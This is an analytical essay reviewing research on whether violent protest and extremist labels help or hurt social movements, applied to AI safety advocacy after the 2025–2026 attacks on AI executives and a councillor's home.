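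This solution is clever, but rain falls on whole regions at a time and regions differ politically, so voting may have been changing differently in wet and dry counties for reasons unrelated to riots. The top of Wasow's range for the effect is also more than five times the bottom, so his evidence supports its direction better than its size.

Violence brought protests more coverage, but it also changed what the coverage was about. PRI (2020) reported from Wasow's data that when both the police and the protesters were violent, a protest received almost three times as much coverage in the New York Times as one that was peaceful on both sides. In the Science News interview *What the 1960s civil rights protests can teach us about fighting racism*, Wasow said that a peaceful protest that made the news predicted a front-page headline about civil rights the next day, while a violent one predicted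 a headline with a word like "riot".

Public concern changed in a similar way. About 5 per cent of Americans called civil rights the country's most important problem in December 1962, and 48 per cent did by the middle of 1963, a year of mass nonviolent protest. Concern about crime and disorder, which Wasow calls "social control", stayed in single digits until the second half of the decade and reached about 41 per cent in August 1967, after a summer of widely reported riots.

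A riot in Los Angeles seems to have had a better result for the people who sympathised with it. In spring 1992 a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a black motorist, and more than 50 people died in the violence that followed. *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands, 2019) compared local votes on education measures before and after the riot. The paper found a marked liberal shift and attributed it mostly to increased political activity among black and white residents. Some of the increase was still visible more than a decade later.

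The two studies are compatible. Wasow measured how white voters across the country chose a president, while Enos and his colleagues measured how one largely liberal area voted on school funding, which was not what the riot was about. A riot could make nearby residents feel that their city had neglected people while making distant viewers want more police. Enos has warned against drawing simple lessons from the 1960s. He told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial politics have changed broadly since then and that the riots of that decade were far more destructive than anything more recent.

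In Spain, riots reduced support for a movement that had not organised them. The 15-M movement began in May 2011 with mass occupations of city squares against austerity and political corruption. Five years later, police evicted squatters from a former bank in Barcelona, and several nights of street violence followed. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza (2019), in *If a fight starts, watch the crowd*, used a survey that happened to be under way at the time. Support for 15-M was about 12 percentage points lower among people who answered after the violence began than among those who answered before.

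That is a very large drop compared with the changes of a few points that most protest experiments find. Committed supporters of 15-M reacted less than weak supporters, opponents and people with no firm view. This is a problem for organisers, because the people they talk to every day are the least likely to have changed their minds. But the study measured reactions within days, and some of those who turned away may have come back.

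### Armed groups and government concessions

Researchers who compare whole campaigns across countries mostly find that violent ones do worse. Wasow cites a 2008 study by Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth in which violent campaigns succeeded about 26 per cent of the time and nonviolent ones about 53 per cent. But people may take up arms where the government is most brutal and peaceful protest has already failed, so the gap does not show that the violent campaigns would have doubled their chances by giving up violence.

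For moderate groups, the more useful comparison is between peaceful campaigns that have an armed group alongside them and those that don't. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared the two in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, using 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that had very large aims, such as bringing down a government. They found that a simultaneous armed struggle had no direct effect on a campaign's chances of success. But campaigns with an armed group alongside them had fewer participants, and smaller campaigns succeeded less often.

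Chenoweth and Schock concluded that mass campaigns often win despite a violent flank and seldom because of one. Their data can't fully settle whether armed groups scare people away from marches or form where marches were already failing to attract a crowd. Armed groups could still plausibly harm a peaceful campaign by keeping people away, because its main strength is the number and variety of people who join it.

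In *Better the Devil You Know?* (2021), Margherita Belgioioso, Stefano Costalli and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch argue that terrorism by a movement's fringe can give its moderate, nonviolent campaign an advantage in dealing with the government. Leaders who would rather concede nothing may make the moderates an offer because the alternative is a stronger extremist group. The researchers found support for this in the record of nonviolent campaigns, where governments were more likely to make concessions when there was terrorism on the fringe.

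This can be true even if Chenoweth and Schock are right. A concession may be a round of talks or a partial reform, which is much less than bringing down a government. Terrorism might therefore reduce the number of people who march and still make ministers more willing to grant the marchers concessions. The bargaining effect also requires the government to believe that the violence will continue, that the moderates are separate from it, and that a deal with them would reduce it. If the attacker acted alone and is already in custody, the government has nothing to bargain over.

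### Why the findings differ

In American research on the 1960s, the apparent effect of violence depends on which outcome is measured. Wasow reviews studies which found that black political violence led, under certain conditions, to higher welfare spending, and that the sense of crisis after riots helped persuade white political and business leaders to support affirmative action. Other studies he cites link the same unrest to higher police spending. Some find methodological faults in this research or no effect. An official who wants to prevent another riot might reasonably fund both welfare and police, and could still lose the next election.

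In 1975 the sociologist William Gamson found that unruly American protest groups had been more successful than peaceful ones, but he suspected that unruliness worked only where people were already inclined to excuse the groups. His cases ended in 1945, before most households had a television. Powerful sympathisers can be harder to keep than the public. A study of black-led protests at universities, also in Wasow's review, found that more disruptive protests made it harder for allies in the administration to support the movement's agenda.

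The effect of violence also depends on who starts it. Wasow found that nonviolent activism was particularly effective when the state or vigilantes attacked the activists. Civil rights organisers understood this and chose Selma, Alabama, for their voting rights protests partly because there were television stations nearby in Montgomery. The cameras recorded the violence against the movement.

All of these studies involve crowds or organised armed groups. The violence over AI has so far come from individuals or very small groups. A single attacker can become famous, but he can't show a government that thousands of angry people support him.

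### Public sympathy for an attacker

On 4 December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York. Police arrested Luigi Mangione five days later, and many people online treated him as a folk hero who had struck back at a hated industry. Two political communication researchers, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, were already running a survey. Their results appeared in Public Opinion Quarterly, and Dolan (2026) describes them in *The “folk hero” narrative surrounding Luigi Mangione increased Democrats’ support for violence*.

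The second wave of the survey ran from 6 November to 17 December and had 2,479 American respondents. The researchers invited small random groups every other day, so the people who answered after the killing should have resembled those who answered before it. Everyone read an invented news story about a man who attacked a political opponent with a baseball bat. They then answered five similar questions on a scale from 0 to 100, including whether they could support the act, whether it could be justified and whether the victim had provoked it.

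Support for violence barely changed in the sample as a whole. Among Democrats, it fell slightly after the killing and rose after the arrest, specifically for violence against Republicans. Vargiu thinks the story people told about the killer mattered more than the killing. Republicans did not become more supportive of violence in return, although the researchers considered the victim more associated with the Republican side.

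The result is worrying but weaker than the headline suggests. Interviews continued for only about nine days after the arrest. If they ran at an even pace, around 530 people answered in that time, and only some were Democrats. One of the five questions asked whether such things happen all the time in America, and people who deplore them could still agree. A separate analysis of the trend found that Democrats became more likely to say the attacker had been provoked, which is quite different from saying they approved.

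Vargiu and Nai also couldn't tell which respondents had seen posts praising Mangione, so they inferred the posts' influence from the timing. They warn against reading the study as evidence that Democrats are violent, and they note that the case was unusual, partly because health insurers are so unpopular. The survey had no questions about support for insurance reform or for groups that campaign for it. The study shows how an attack might become more acceptable to people who share the attacker's grievance, but not how it affects everyone else's support for reform.

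This sympathy has already spread to AI. In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) found online comments sympathetic to the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home, including one that read "this should be a nightly occurrence." He also notes reports that Mangione inspired the suspect, who had allegedly suggested "Luigi'ing" chief executives in a podcast interview months earlier. A few comments don't measure public opinion, but the approval of a few hundred people may be enough for a potential imitator.

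### Attacks and threats connected with AI

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to shelter in place because a man had threatened to attack staff at its offices (Nolan, 2026, *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*). He had co-founded Stop AI, which said he had assaulted another member in an argument over access to the group's money and had renounced nonviolence. The group expelled him and warned the police. No attack on the offices followed.

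Of the AI cases so far, this one has the closest link to an organisation. A founder of a group that already broke the law came to reject its rule against violence, as critics of radical tactics would predict. But his colleagues noticed, threw him out and reported him. A man with the same views and no group around him might have gone unnoticed until he acted.

Early on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data center project in his district. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* notes that the attacker left a message reading "No Data Centers". The message is the main public evidence of a motive, and it does not mention extinction or superintelligence or connect the shooting to any of the local groups that oppose data centers.

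The firebombing of Altman's home came four days later, at about 4 a.m. on 10 April. According to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), it set fire to an exterior gate and injured nobody. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside.

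The evidence of a political motive is stronger here than in Indianapolis. Police found a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction". HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home* (2026), which reprints the Justice Department's announcement, describes the document as a call for others to kill AI executives and investors. The document also listed names and what purported to be home addresses. Prosecutors allege that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman.

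California prosecutors have charged Moreno-Gama with attempted murder, attempted arson and other crimes, with possible sentences from 19 years to life. He also faces federal charges over an unregistered firearm and the destruction of property with explosives, which carry maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years respectively. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, as the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* reported.

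Moreno-Gama's lawyer, the public defender Diamond Ward, disputes the official account of his intent. She called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, called it "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life" in Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for mental health diversion, an alternative to ordinary prosecution. Ward was not pursuing diversion at the time, but maintained that he had been in acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

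Moreno-Gama's known link to an organisation is slight. PauseAI said he had no role in the group but had joined its forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted around 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had flagged one as "ambiguous". PauseAI has an interest in playing down the link, but Discord said it banned him for "off-platform behavior", which is consistent with PauseAI's account.

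Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two more people over a gunshot near Altman's property. As of mid-April it was unclear whether the shot had anything to do with him, so it doesn't belong in a count of anti-AI attacks without further evidence.

The deadliest cases that people connect with AI safety, those of the so-called Zizians, have the weakest connection to AI. They are a loose circle around a blogger known as Ziz, who came out of the Bay Area rationalist community, where worry about AI and extinction is common. News reports link the circle to six deaths between 2022 and 2025, including those of two associates. California prosecutors charged one associate with murdering a landlord in January 2025. The landlord was due to testify against others in the circle who had allegedly attacked him in 2022.

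Three days after the landlord's death, a US Border Patrol agent died in a shootout during a traffic stop in Vermont. Federal prosecutors charged another associate with the agent's murder and announced in August 2025 that they would seek the death penalty. Maryland police had arrested Ziz in February 2025, and a federal grand jury later added a charge of being an armed fugitive.

None of these prosecutions depends on a motive related to AI, so they are poor evidence that people will kill to stop it. The circle had also fallen out with AI safety organisations years before the killings. In 2019, police arrested Ziz and three others who had blocked the entrance to a retreat connected with the Center for Applied Rationality, a training group with close ties to AI safety researchers. The cases can still damage the field's reputation, because "a violent cult that worried about AI" is easier to remember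 than a dispute between a landlord and his tenants.

### How large the threat is

Lubrano sees the attack on Altman's home as part of a "quiet escalation" over about fifteen years. He expects attacks to continue both on people who represent technology and on infrastructure. His recent examples include a German group that cut off power to thousands of people in Berlin and the alleged sabotage of electrical sites near armament factories in France.

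Including these cases makes the threat look larger, and whether to include them is a matter of definition. Someone who attacks the electricity supply of an arms factory may hate industrial society, war or the state, and might have done the same if chatbots did not exist. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research organisation, describes another borderline case, in which protesters burned a data center in Kathmandu, Nepal, during unrest over problems such as corruption and unemployment. The Soufan Center acknowledged that the building was not an AI facility, but thought such buildings could become symbolic targets if people blamed AI for lost jobs.

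Lubrano also concedes that no comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks exists and that researchers have often misclassified them. Without one, it is hard to know whether attacks have become more common or people have started to notice them. The American record is much too short to help, with three clear cases between November 2025 and April 2026: the threat to OpenAI, the shooting in Indianapolis and the firebombing. If such events happened independently at a steady rate, three in six months would be compatible with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8 per six months, and the count could double or halve next year by chance alone.

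By October the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large Washington think tank, had taken up the question. In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, McCabe (2026) compared the record of anti-AI violence with the history of how new terrorist causes emerge. This is a sensible approach to a cause with so few cases of its own, but such comparisons are biased because historians remember the causes that produced terrorism and tend to forget the many angry movements that didn't.

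Analysts agree more about what the incidents don't show. The HSToday analysis finds no proof of a unified movement and suggests it may be too early to call anti-AI violence organised, though it treats the grievance as serious. Another researcher, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, supports Lubrano's warning against lumping peaceful critics together with violent ones, as The National (2026) reported in July. US law enforcement adopted an official threat category that is broader than this warning would suggest.

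A small number of attacks can still be serious for the people at risk. Companies have to plan for even a single attacker, and several have increased protection for their executives. But any particular critic of AI is very unlikely to be dangerous. Nolan cites a March 2026 poll in which 46 per cent of American voters viewed AI negatively, which amounts to tens of millions of people.

### Whether warnings of extinction cause violence

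After the firebombing, some people online blamed "AI doomers", a mocking name for those who think AI could destroy humanity. Fortune (2026) described Moreno-Gama as a 20-year-old "AI doomer". The accusation is more than guilt by association, because someone who believes that a handful of executives are about to cause the death of everyone on Earth might conclude that killing one of them is self-defence. Critics think that people who spread that belief should expect someone to reach that conclusion.

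The document in the Altman case supports a limited version of this claim. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote about extinction, and he chose targets that make sense only to someone who blames AI companies for it. So the warnings probably influenced how he understood his actions and whom he targeted. Whether he would have hurt somebody anyway is much less clear. If he was psychotic, as his lawyer maintains, he might have taken up another cause, although illness and sincere belief can both contribute to an attack. No court has yet tested either account at trial.

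Advocates have a good reply to the stronger claim that their warnings generally incite violence. If 50 million people (an invented figure) had heard a serious warning about extinction from AI and it led one of them to attack someone, the warning would not have led the other 49,999,999 to violence. Violence over AI also doesn't require a fear of extinction. The message in Indianapolis was about data centers, and the killing of Thompson involved an industry that nobody accuses of risking human extinction.

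The companies have issued many of the same warnings. Nolan points out that technology executives have told the public for years that AI could help people build bioweapons, put masses of people out of work and possibly end humanity. Altman and other company heads also endorsed the 2023 extinction statement. If saying that AI might kill everyone is incitement, then Altman is guilty of it too, which is absurd. After the attack, he wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", while asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

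These replies don't fully resolve the problem. Even a rare reaction becomes likely somewhere once the audience is large enough, and advocates are trying to reach as many people as possible. Some activists also call people murderers, whereas executives who warn about extinction don't usually say that about their rivals. There are too few AI cases to tell whether language that blames named individuals is more dangerous than language that calls for a law.

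The argument from self-defence also has a practical flaw. Several companies in more than one country are building advanced AI, and the death of one chief executive would leave their staff, computers and investors in place. It would probably also make legislators less willing to meet anyone who shared the killer's fears. A person can therefore believe that the danger is extreme and still think violence would make it worse. Because a desperate person may weigh these consequences differently, many advocates also reject violence on moral grounds.

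In a March 2023 essay for Time, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that states should be willing to bomb a rogue data center to uphold an international ban. Any ban relies on some threat of force, as laws against burglary do, and Yudkowsky was writing about enforcement by governments, not violence by activists. Readers who see only a cropped screenshot of the essay may miss the difference, and opponents have no reason to explain it.

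Whether the warnings are true matters more than any of this. People would expect scientists who found a dangerous fault in a reactor to describe it accurately, without exaggeration, and explain what lawful action could fix it, even if an unstable person might attack the reactor's owner. Lubrano also warns that ignoring or condemning people's concerns about technology could itself increase the risk of extremism. This is plausible, but he doesn't test it against cases.

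Violence also makes it awkward to grant reasonable demands. New York was already considering a pause on new data centers before the attacks of April 2026, and it announced a moratorium within months of them. Veilleux-Lepage told The National that many in the technology industry had reacted wrongly to the moratorium, and that executives too often treat regulation as a concession to extremists. Opponents of almost any AI law can now accuse its supporters of making such a concession, including legislators who wrote their bills before the attacks.

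## What being called extremist does to public opinion and to activists

An extremist label is a public or official description of a group as extremist or terrorist, whether or not the group has used violence. Anyone can easily apply one to a movement within hours of an attack. US law enforcement has adopted a category called "anti-tech violent extremism". Most research on the effects of such labels comes from outside AI safety, chiefly from studies of climate protest, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and the radical left in Sweden.

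An extremist label could damage a movement if people come to like the activists less or become more willing to see the police break up their protests. It could also lead activists, and people thinking of joining them, to decide that a connection with the group isn't worth the risk. Experiments can measure the public's reaction fairly well, but much of what researchers know about activists comes from interviews, which are weaker evidence of cause and effect.

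### How "eco-terrorism" gets into the news

Environmentalists have faced a similar label for about forty years. Ron Arnold, an American campaigner against environmentalism, claims to have coined "eco-terrorism" in the 1980s to warn people about what he considered a threat. The FBI adopted the term, and its 2002 definition covered criminal violence against property as well as people, so an activist who burned down a building could count as a terrorist even after checking that nobody was inside.

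*Between Scare Quotes and Criminalization* (Wuebben, Nasrawin and Meinhold, 2026) examined 204 English-language articles from 2020 to 2024 that used "eco-terrorism" or a similar term. It recorded who had used the label and whether the article accepted it or kept its distance, for example by putting it in quotation marks. About 64 per cent of the articles accepted the label and 32 per cent kept their distance. In 99 of the 131 articles that accepted it, reporters were passing on a label used by a politician, a government official or the police. Journalists used it themselves in 42.

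Whether an outlet accepted the label depended heavily on its politics. Right-wing outlets accepted it in 94 per cent of their articles and centrist outlets in half, while left-wing outlets distanced themselves from it in 75 per cent. Readers of different newspapers could therefore form different views about whether the same activists were terrorists.

Reporters may have become more careful over time. In an earlier study, Sumner and Weidman examined 594 American articles from 1999 to 2009 and found that 85 per cent accepted the label. Acceptance in news reports was 86 per cent in that study and 57 per cent in the later one. It stayed about the same in opinion pieces (84 and 85 per cent) and changed only a little in readers' letters (82 and 76 per cent).

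This comparison is rough because fewer than a quarter of the later articles were American, and Wuebben and colleagues' sample left out some fringe websites that would probably have accepted the label.

The study's sample also included 13 articles from state-aligned outlets, mostly in Azerbaijan, that used "eco-terror" to mean the destruction of forests and rivers by an enemy state. Because every article contained the term, the study can't show how often the press covers climate protest without it. When the Spanish group Futuro Vegetal vandalised the footballer Lionel Messi's mansion in 2024, most major outlets wrote about "climate activists" or "ecologists", although the Spanish police had earlier classed the group as eco-terrorist.

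Quotation marks may also protect a group less than editors hope. In March 2024 arsonists attacked a power line near Tesla's factory in Germany, and Elon Musk called them "the dumbest eco-terrorists on Earth". The BBC's headline put the phrase in quotation marks and accurately attributed it to Musk, but a reader who skimmed it may still remember "eco-terrorists" and forget who said it. Wuebben and colleagues studied articles rather than readers, so they couldn't test whether this happens.

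A person can be called extremist just for predicting violence. At a climate rally in 2021, the Canadian environmentalist David Suzuki warned that people would blow up pipelines if leaders kept ignoring the problem. A senior member of Alberta's government responded with a motion to denounce him and "incitements of violent eco-terrorism". Suzuki had meant the prediction as a reason for the government to act, but his opponents treated it as a threat. An AI safety advocate who tells legislators that inaction will drive desperate people to violence runs the same risk.

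### What labels and hostile coverage do to public opinion

Reporters can affect opinion without using a label, by choosing which part of a protest to describe. For example, headline writers had to choose between two events on one day in October 2019, when about 350,000 people marched peacefully for Catalan independence and a smaller crowd later threw bottles at the police.

In *Violence on Many Sides*, Edwards and Arnon (2019) used survey experiments in Israel and the United States to test how much such choices matter. They varied whether the protesters threatened harm, whether they carried arms and which social group they belonged to. Some participants read about armed clashes, for example, and others about protesters forming a human chain and chanting slogans. The threat of harm had the largest effect on both whether participants considered the protest violent and whether they wanted the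 authorities to repress it. In *More Than Reporting*, their summary for general readers, Edwards and Arnon put the rise in support for rounding up and arresting protesters at 10 per cent or more.

It is reasonable for people to want more policing of a protest that threatens them. It is more troubling that participants were also more willing to repress protesters from other social groups, even though they did not think those protesters were more violent. Support for repressing harmless outsiders was at least as high as for repressing threatening members of the participants' own group. A peaceful record may therefore protect activists less than they expect if the public sees them as outsiders.

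Unlike those experiments, which changed the facts of the story, *What Does the “Terrorist” Label Really Do?* (Baele, Sterck and colleagues, 2019) changed only one word. Its 481 participants read a press article about a street shooting that called the gunman a "terrorist", a "shooter" or an "Islamist". Both "terrorist" and "Islamist" had very strong effects on how participants saw the security situation and which policies they wanted.

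This is good evidence that the word matters when somebody has already fired a gun. It is much weaker evidence about a group that blocks a door, because readers might refuse to believe that such people are terrorists. The sample was also small, with about 160 people per version if the researchers divided it evenly, and small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it. Feick, Donnay and McCabe found in 2021 that the label had little effect on people's sense of threat compared with emotional descriptions of the violence.

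Ben Sasson-Gordis and Yakter, in *Is terrorism necessarily violent?*, tested the terror label on several kinds of action, including nonviolent ones. In May 2022 they showed 2,005 Israeli Jews a sentence in which Israeli leaders condemned one of four Palestinian actions: an attempt to kill Israelis, a campaign for an economic boycott, a petition to the international court in The Hague, or illegal building in the West Bank. Half the versions also called the action a kind of terror, such as "legal terror" for the petition. Participants then rated, from 1 to 10, how far they agreed that the action was terrorism, that it was legitimate, and that Israel was justified in using force to stop it.

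Participants' judgments depended more on what the Palestinians had done than on what the leaders called it. Participants rated the nonviolent actions about 1.8 points lower than violence on the terrorism question. Adding the label raised agreement that the nonviolent actions were terrorism from 6.4 to 6.8, but did not measurably change how legitimate people considered those actions. Support for force rose by about a quarter of a point, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.088).

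These average effects were small, but the label had a larger effect on people who voted for centrist parties. It raised their agreement that nonviolent actions were terrorism from 6.1 to 6.9, and their support for force from 6.3 to 7.2. The estimated share of centrists who strongly supported force (a score of 8 or more) rose from 38 to 53 per cent. Voters on the left and right hardly changed their views, presumably because they had already made up their minds.

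The researchers had not predicted this. Before the experiment, they registered two competing hypotheses, that the label would most affect the right or that it would most affect the left. A second experiment with 1,135 Americans, about Iran instead of the Palestinians, also found the largest shift in the middle, among political independents. That is encouraging, because unexpected results in one part of a sample often disappear when a study is repeated. It is not decisive, because the Americans were a convenience sample and included so few independents that the researchers had to combine violent and nonviolent actions in the analysis.

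Both experiments asked people about a foreign or national adversary. Israeli participants gave even unlabelled nonviolent actions scores above the middle of the scale, while the Americans, for whom Iran was a more distant worry, scored them in the lower half. Advocates who are fellow citizens would probably start lower still. The label might then seem too absurd to believe. But most people know very little about groups such as PauseAI, and in that respect they are more like the Israeli centrists than like voters with settled views. I would expect

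 a label to do more damage to an unknown group than to a famous one, though neither experiment tested this.

People may also express an opinion in a survey without acting on it. Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, therefore tested whether hostile coverage changed how much people gave to a climate charity. Their 1,907 British participants earned up to £2 by counting zeros in tables of numbers. They then read a short news item, neutral or negative in tone, about climate activists who used moderate or radical tactics, and decided how much of their earnings to donate.

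People who read the negative version gave 20.2 per cent of their earnings, compared with 22.9 per cent for those who read the neutral one. The difference of 2.6 points just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), and the data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of about 5 points. If the loss is real, it is large enough to matter to a charity, at more than a tenth of what it would otherwise have received.

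The hostile tone had a clearer effect on opinions of the activists. It lowered the rated acceptability of their behaviour from 52.5 to 47.5 out of 100, but didn't change how effective people thought they were. It also reduced the acceptability of moderate tactics about four times as much as that of radical ones. This result needs replicating, because it comes from an exploratory analysis and the interaction was very small. It is plausible, though, because participants already disliked the radical tactics, so their approval had less room to fall. If the result holds up, hostile articles reduce approval of groups that march more than approval of groups that block roads.

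### Persuading people and frightening them

A government that calls protesters criminals may persuade people that the protesters are bad. It may also frighten people without changing their opinions, because they learn from the label that the government disapproves of protest and might punish anyone who takes part. Researchers can separate persuasion from deterrence by asking people both what they think of a protest and whether they would join one.

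*Propaganda as Protest Prevention* (2020) reports an experiment in China in which participants read about different government responses to environmental protests. Negative labels changed participants' willingness to protest but not their opinion of the protests, which fits deterrence better than persuasion. The effect depended on how much a person supported the government, and the labels seemed to widen the divide between its supporters and critics.

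In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, Huang found an even sharper split between opinion and behaviour. Crude, heavy-handed Chinese propaganda worsened people's opinion of the regime but also made them less willing to protest. Persuasion can't easily explain this combination. Huang argues that the propaganda discouraged protest by demonstrating the state's power.

A later experiment in China found signs of persuasion as well. *Message or Messenger?* (Arnon, Edwards and Li, 2023) again used environmental protests and found that labels accusing protesters of being violent criminals increased support for repressing them. This partly conflicts with the 2020 result, but the two may be compatible, since a person could think no worse of a protest and still accept that the police should deal with people the authorities call criminals.

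Arnon and colleagues found that labels from the government had no more effect than labels from other sources, which suggests that the labels changed at least some people's real opinions. If participants had endorsed repression only because they thought this was the safe answer, the government's labels should have had more effect.

If that finding applies elsewhere, a company or a newspaper columnist could damage a group's reputation as much as a police agency could. But deterring activists requires someone who can carry out the threat, and a columnist can't arrest anyone.

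The Chinese findings on deterrence are also the least likely to apply in a democracy. In China, official disapproval carries a believable threat of punishment, and people have good reason to hide their opinions in surveys. An American who hears a senator call marchers extremists will seldom expect to go to prison for marching, and will probably hear other politicians dispute the label. People who are on visas or hope to get security clearances have more reason to worry. *Twisted Tongue* (2025), a study of China's sudden change of COVID policy in late 2022, argues that even there, heavy-handed slogans may lose some of their deterrent effect in a crisis because citizens can use them to justify resisting local officials.

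### Four Swedish groups with one label

Sweden is a better guide to how an official label affects activists in a democracy. Its government had used the term "violence-affirming extremism" mainly for Islamist terrorism, but a national plan in 2011 extended it to white supremacists and to what officials call the autonomous left. The term covers people who approve of political violence as well as those who commit it. In 2014 the government appointed a national coordinator, whose office named particular groups in its material and encouraged all 290 municipalities to write their own plans against extremism. Much of the work fell to teachers, social workers and youth leaders.

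The coordinator's material named four groups on the radical left. *The Consequences of Soft Repression* (Jämte and Ellefsen, 2020) compared them using a database of 3,836 protests that the wider movement reported between 1997 and 2016. In the table, "violent" protests include property damage as well as attacks on people.

| Group | Protests | Violent share | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allt åt Alla ("Everything to Everyone") | 218 | 0.5% | Fairly open |
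| SUF, an anarchist youth federation | 939 | 1.0% | Fairly open |
| AFA (Anti-Fascist Action) | 501 | 53.3% | Closed |
| Revolutionary Front | 241 | 67.6% | Closed |

All four groups call themselves revolutionary and do not feel bound by the law, and about a quarter of Allt åt Alla's protests used tactics such as blockades or squatting. But a group that squats in buildings is very different from one that mostly attacks its opponents or their property.

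Jämte and Ellefsen also interviewed 31 activists in 2017 and 2018. Twenty were mainly active in the labelled groups, and eleven came from related groups that the government had not named. They asked the activists how the label had affected them personally, their organisations and the movement.

The clearest effects were on individuals. Activists feared that the label would make them lose a job or a flat, or that neo-Nazis would find out where they lived. Many responded by policing themselves. Stefan, a member of Allt åt Alla, worked at a school that was supposed to counter violence-affirming extremism. His conversations with colleagues about his housing campaign went well, but he was afraid to mention which organisation ran it, so colleagues who agreed with him might not have known what to join.

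Organisations lost some practical opportunities. SUF had once set up bookstalls in schools, but an activist thought the label would now make such visits very difficult. Others found it harder to get their own explanation of a protest into the news. These problems varied by town, and some groups avoided them by booking rooms under another name.

Some activists enjoyed the label and considered it proof that the state took them seriously. One spoke of wearing it "like a crown". Ivan, from the Revolutionary Front, thought his own group belonged on the list because it was the most violent, but he was puzzled to see SUF there, which he didn't respect in the same way. But Liza, from SUF, feared that the label would attract people who liked violence and put off everyone who didn't.

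The label made alliances in the wider movement more awkward. Political parties hesitated to join events where a labelled group would be present. Journalists and opponents pressed unlabelled groups to disown the labelled ones, and some unlabelled groups quarrelled internally over whether to do so. Joint protests still became more common after 2010, so the damage was limited. Activists also felt that the public had begun to see ordinary civil disobedience as extreme, but their impressions can't establish that public opinion had changed.

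The label was part of a policy meant to prevent violence, but Jämte and Ellefsen conclude that it did most to demobilise the open, inclusive groups, which were hardly ever violent. The militant groups recruited selectively and in secret, so they had little need for school visits or a good reputation, and the label may have helped them attract the kind of member they wanted.

This conclusion is plausible, but it rests on what activists said about themselves. The study included fewer members of the militant groups, who were harder to reach, and a militant who says the label didn't bother him may be showing off. Only two of the 31 interviewees had left the movement. People the label had frightened away completely were unlikely to be interviewed, so the study may understate how many people the label deterred. The study also has no membership figures from before and after the government named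 the groups.

Violent tactics declined markedly in the movement after 2010, at about the time the label came into use, and the study can't rule out that the label contributed. The activists attributed the decline more to police operations, which they said had weakened AFA and helped to break up the Revolutionary Front in 2015.

Swedish anarchists may also react differently from people who want to influence legislation. An activist who already regards the state as an enemy can take its disapproval as a compliment, but a policy researcher who needs meetings with legislators or a volunteer who hopes to work in government can't. AI safety advocates would probably feel less pride and censor themselves more. On the other hand, the Swedish government told schools which organisations to watch for. An employer has less to act on when a category names no organisations, although it is also harder for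 any group to show that it isn't included.

### Why one category hides the moderates

The Swedish figures show how a broad category can hide large differences between groups. Together, the four groups reported 1,899 protests, of which about 23 per cent were violent. The rate was about 1 per cent for the two open groups and 58 per cent for the two closed groups. A headteacher who knew only that a group was on the list might reasonably expect nearly one in four of its protests to be violent, and would be wrong about both kinds of group.

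The list therefore made SUF look more than twenty times as violent as it was and the Revolutionary Front look about a third as violent as it was. When officials group militants with people who hand out leaflets, the militants gain some respectability and the leafleters lose some.

A shared label therefore reduces the number of people who might view moderates more favorably because of the contrast with radicals. This can happen even if everyone who hears the label likes peaceful protest and hates violence, because they can no longer tell which group is which. Informal names such as "doomer", which has also appeared in political campaigns, can cause the same confusion.

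A moderate group can try to correct the mistake, but its spokesperson then has to say "we are not the people who firebombed that house", which puts the group and the firebomb in the same sentence. Activists from unlabelled Swedish groups described interviews in which the main question became whether they condemned somebody else. Answering that question leaves them less time to discuss their own proposals.

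Some extremist labels are fair. Somebody who tries to kill an executive for a political cause fits most definitions of terrorism, and the police need some way to keep track of such people. But a category becomes a problem when it covers beliefs or sympathies as well as conduct. Sumner and Weidman recommended that reporters describe what activists did, with words such as "trespassing", "vandalism" or "arson", which lets readers condemn an arsonist without mistaking a trespasser for one.

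## When arrests, prosecutions and bans weaken or strengthen a movement

A government can call a group extremist using almost no resources, but arresting its members or banning it takes police officers, courts and prison places, and the results are harder to predict. This already matters to AI safety advocates because one AI protester has gone to jail.

Hard repression can deter people from protesting by making them fear punishment. It can also backfire by increasing support for the movement or participation in it. It can also lead to substitution, in which activists who face punishment for one tactic switch to another. A single crackdown can have all of these effects on different people. If the police arrest everyone at a blockade, a nervous student may go home for good, the student's angry mother may join the next march, and one of the organisers may decide that cutting cables at night is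 safer.

### How repression can push activists from one tactic to another

Some early statistical studies found that repression reduced dissent, and others found that it increased it. Lichbach (1987), in *Deterrence or Escalation?*, explained these opposing results by treating an opposition group as a rational actor that chooses between peaceful and violent tactics. If the state punishes one more heavily, the other becomes relatively more attractive. His model predicts that heavier repression of peaceful protest will reduce peaceful protest and increase violence. Whether total dissent rises or falls depends on how far the government accommodates the group's demands.

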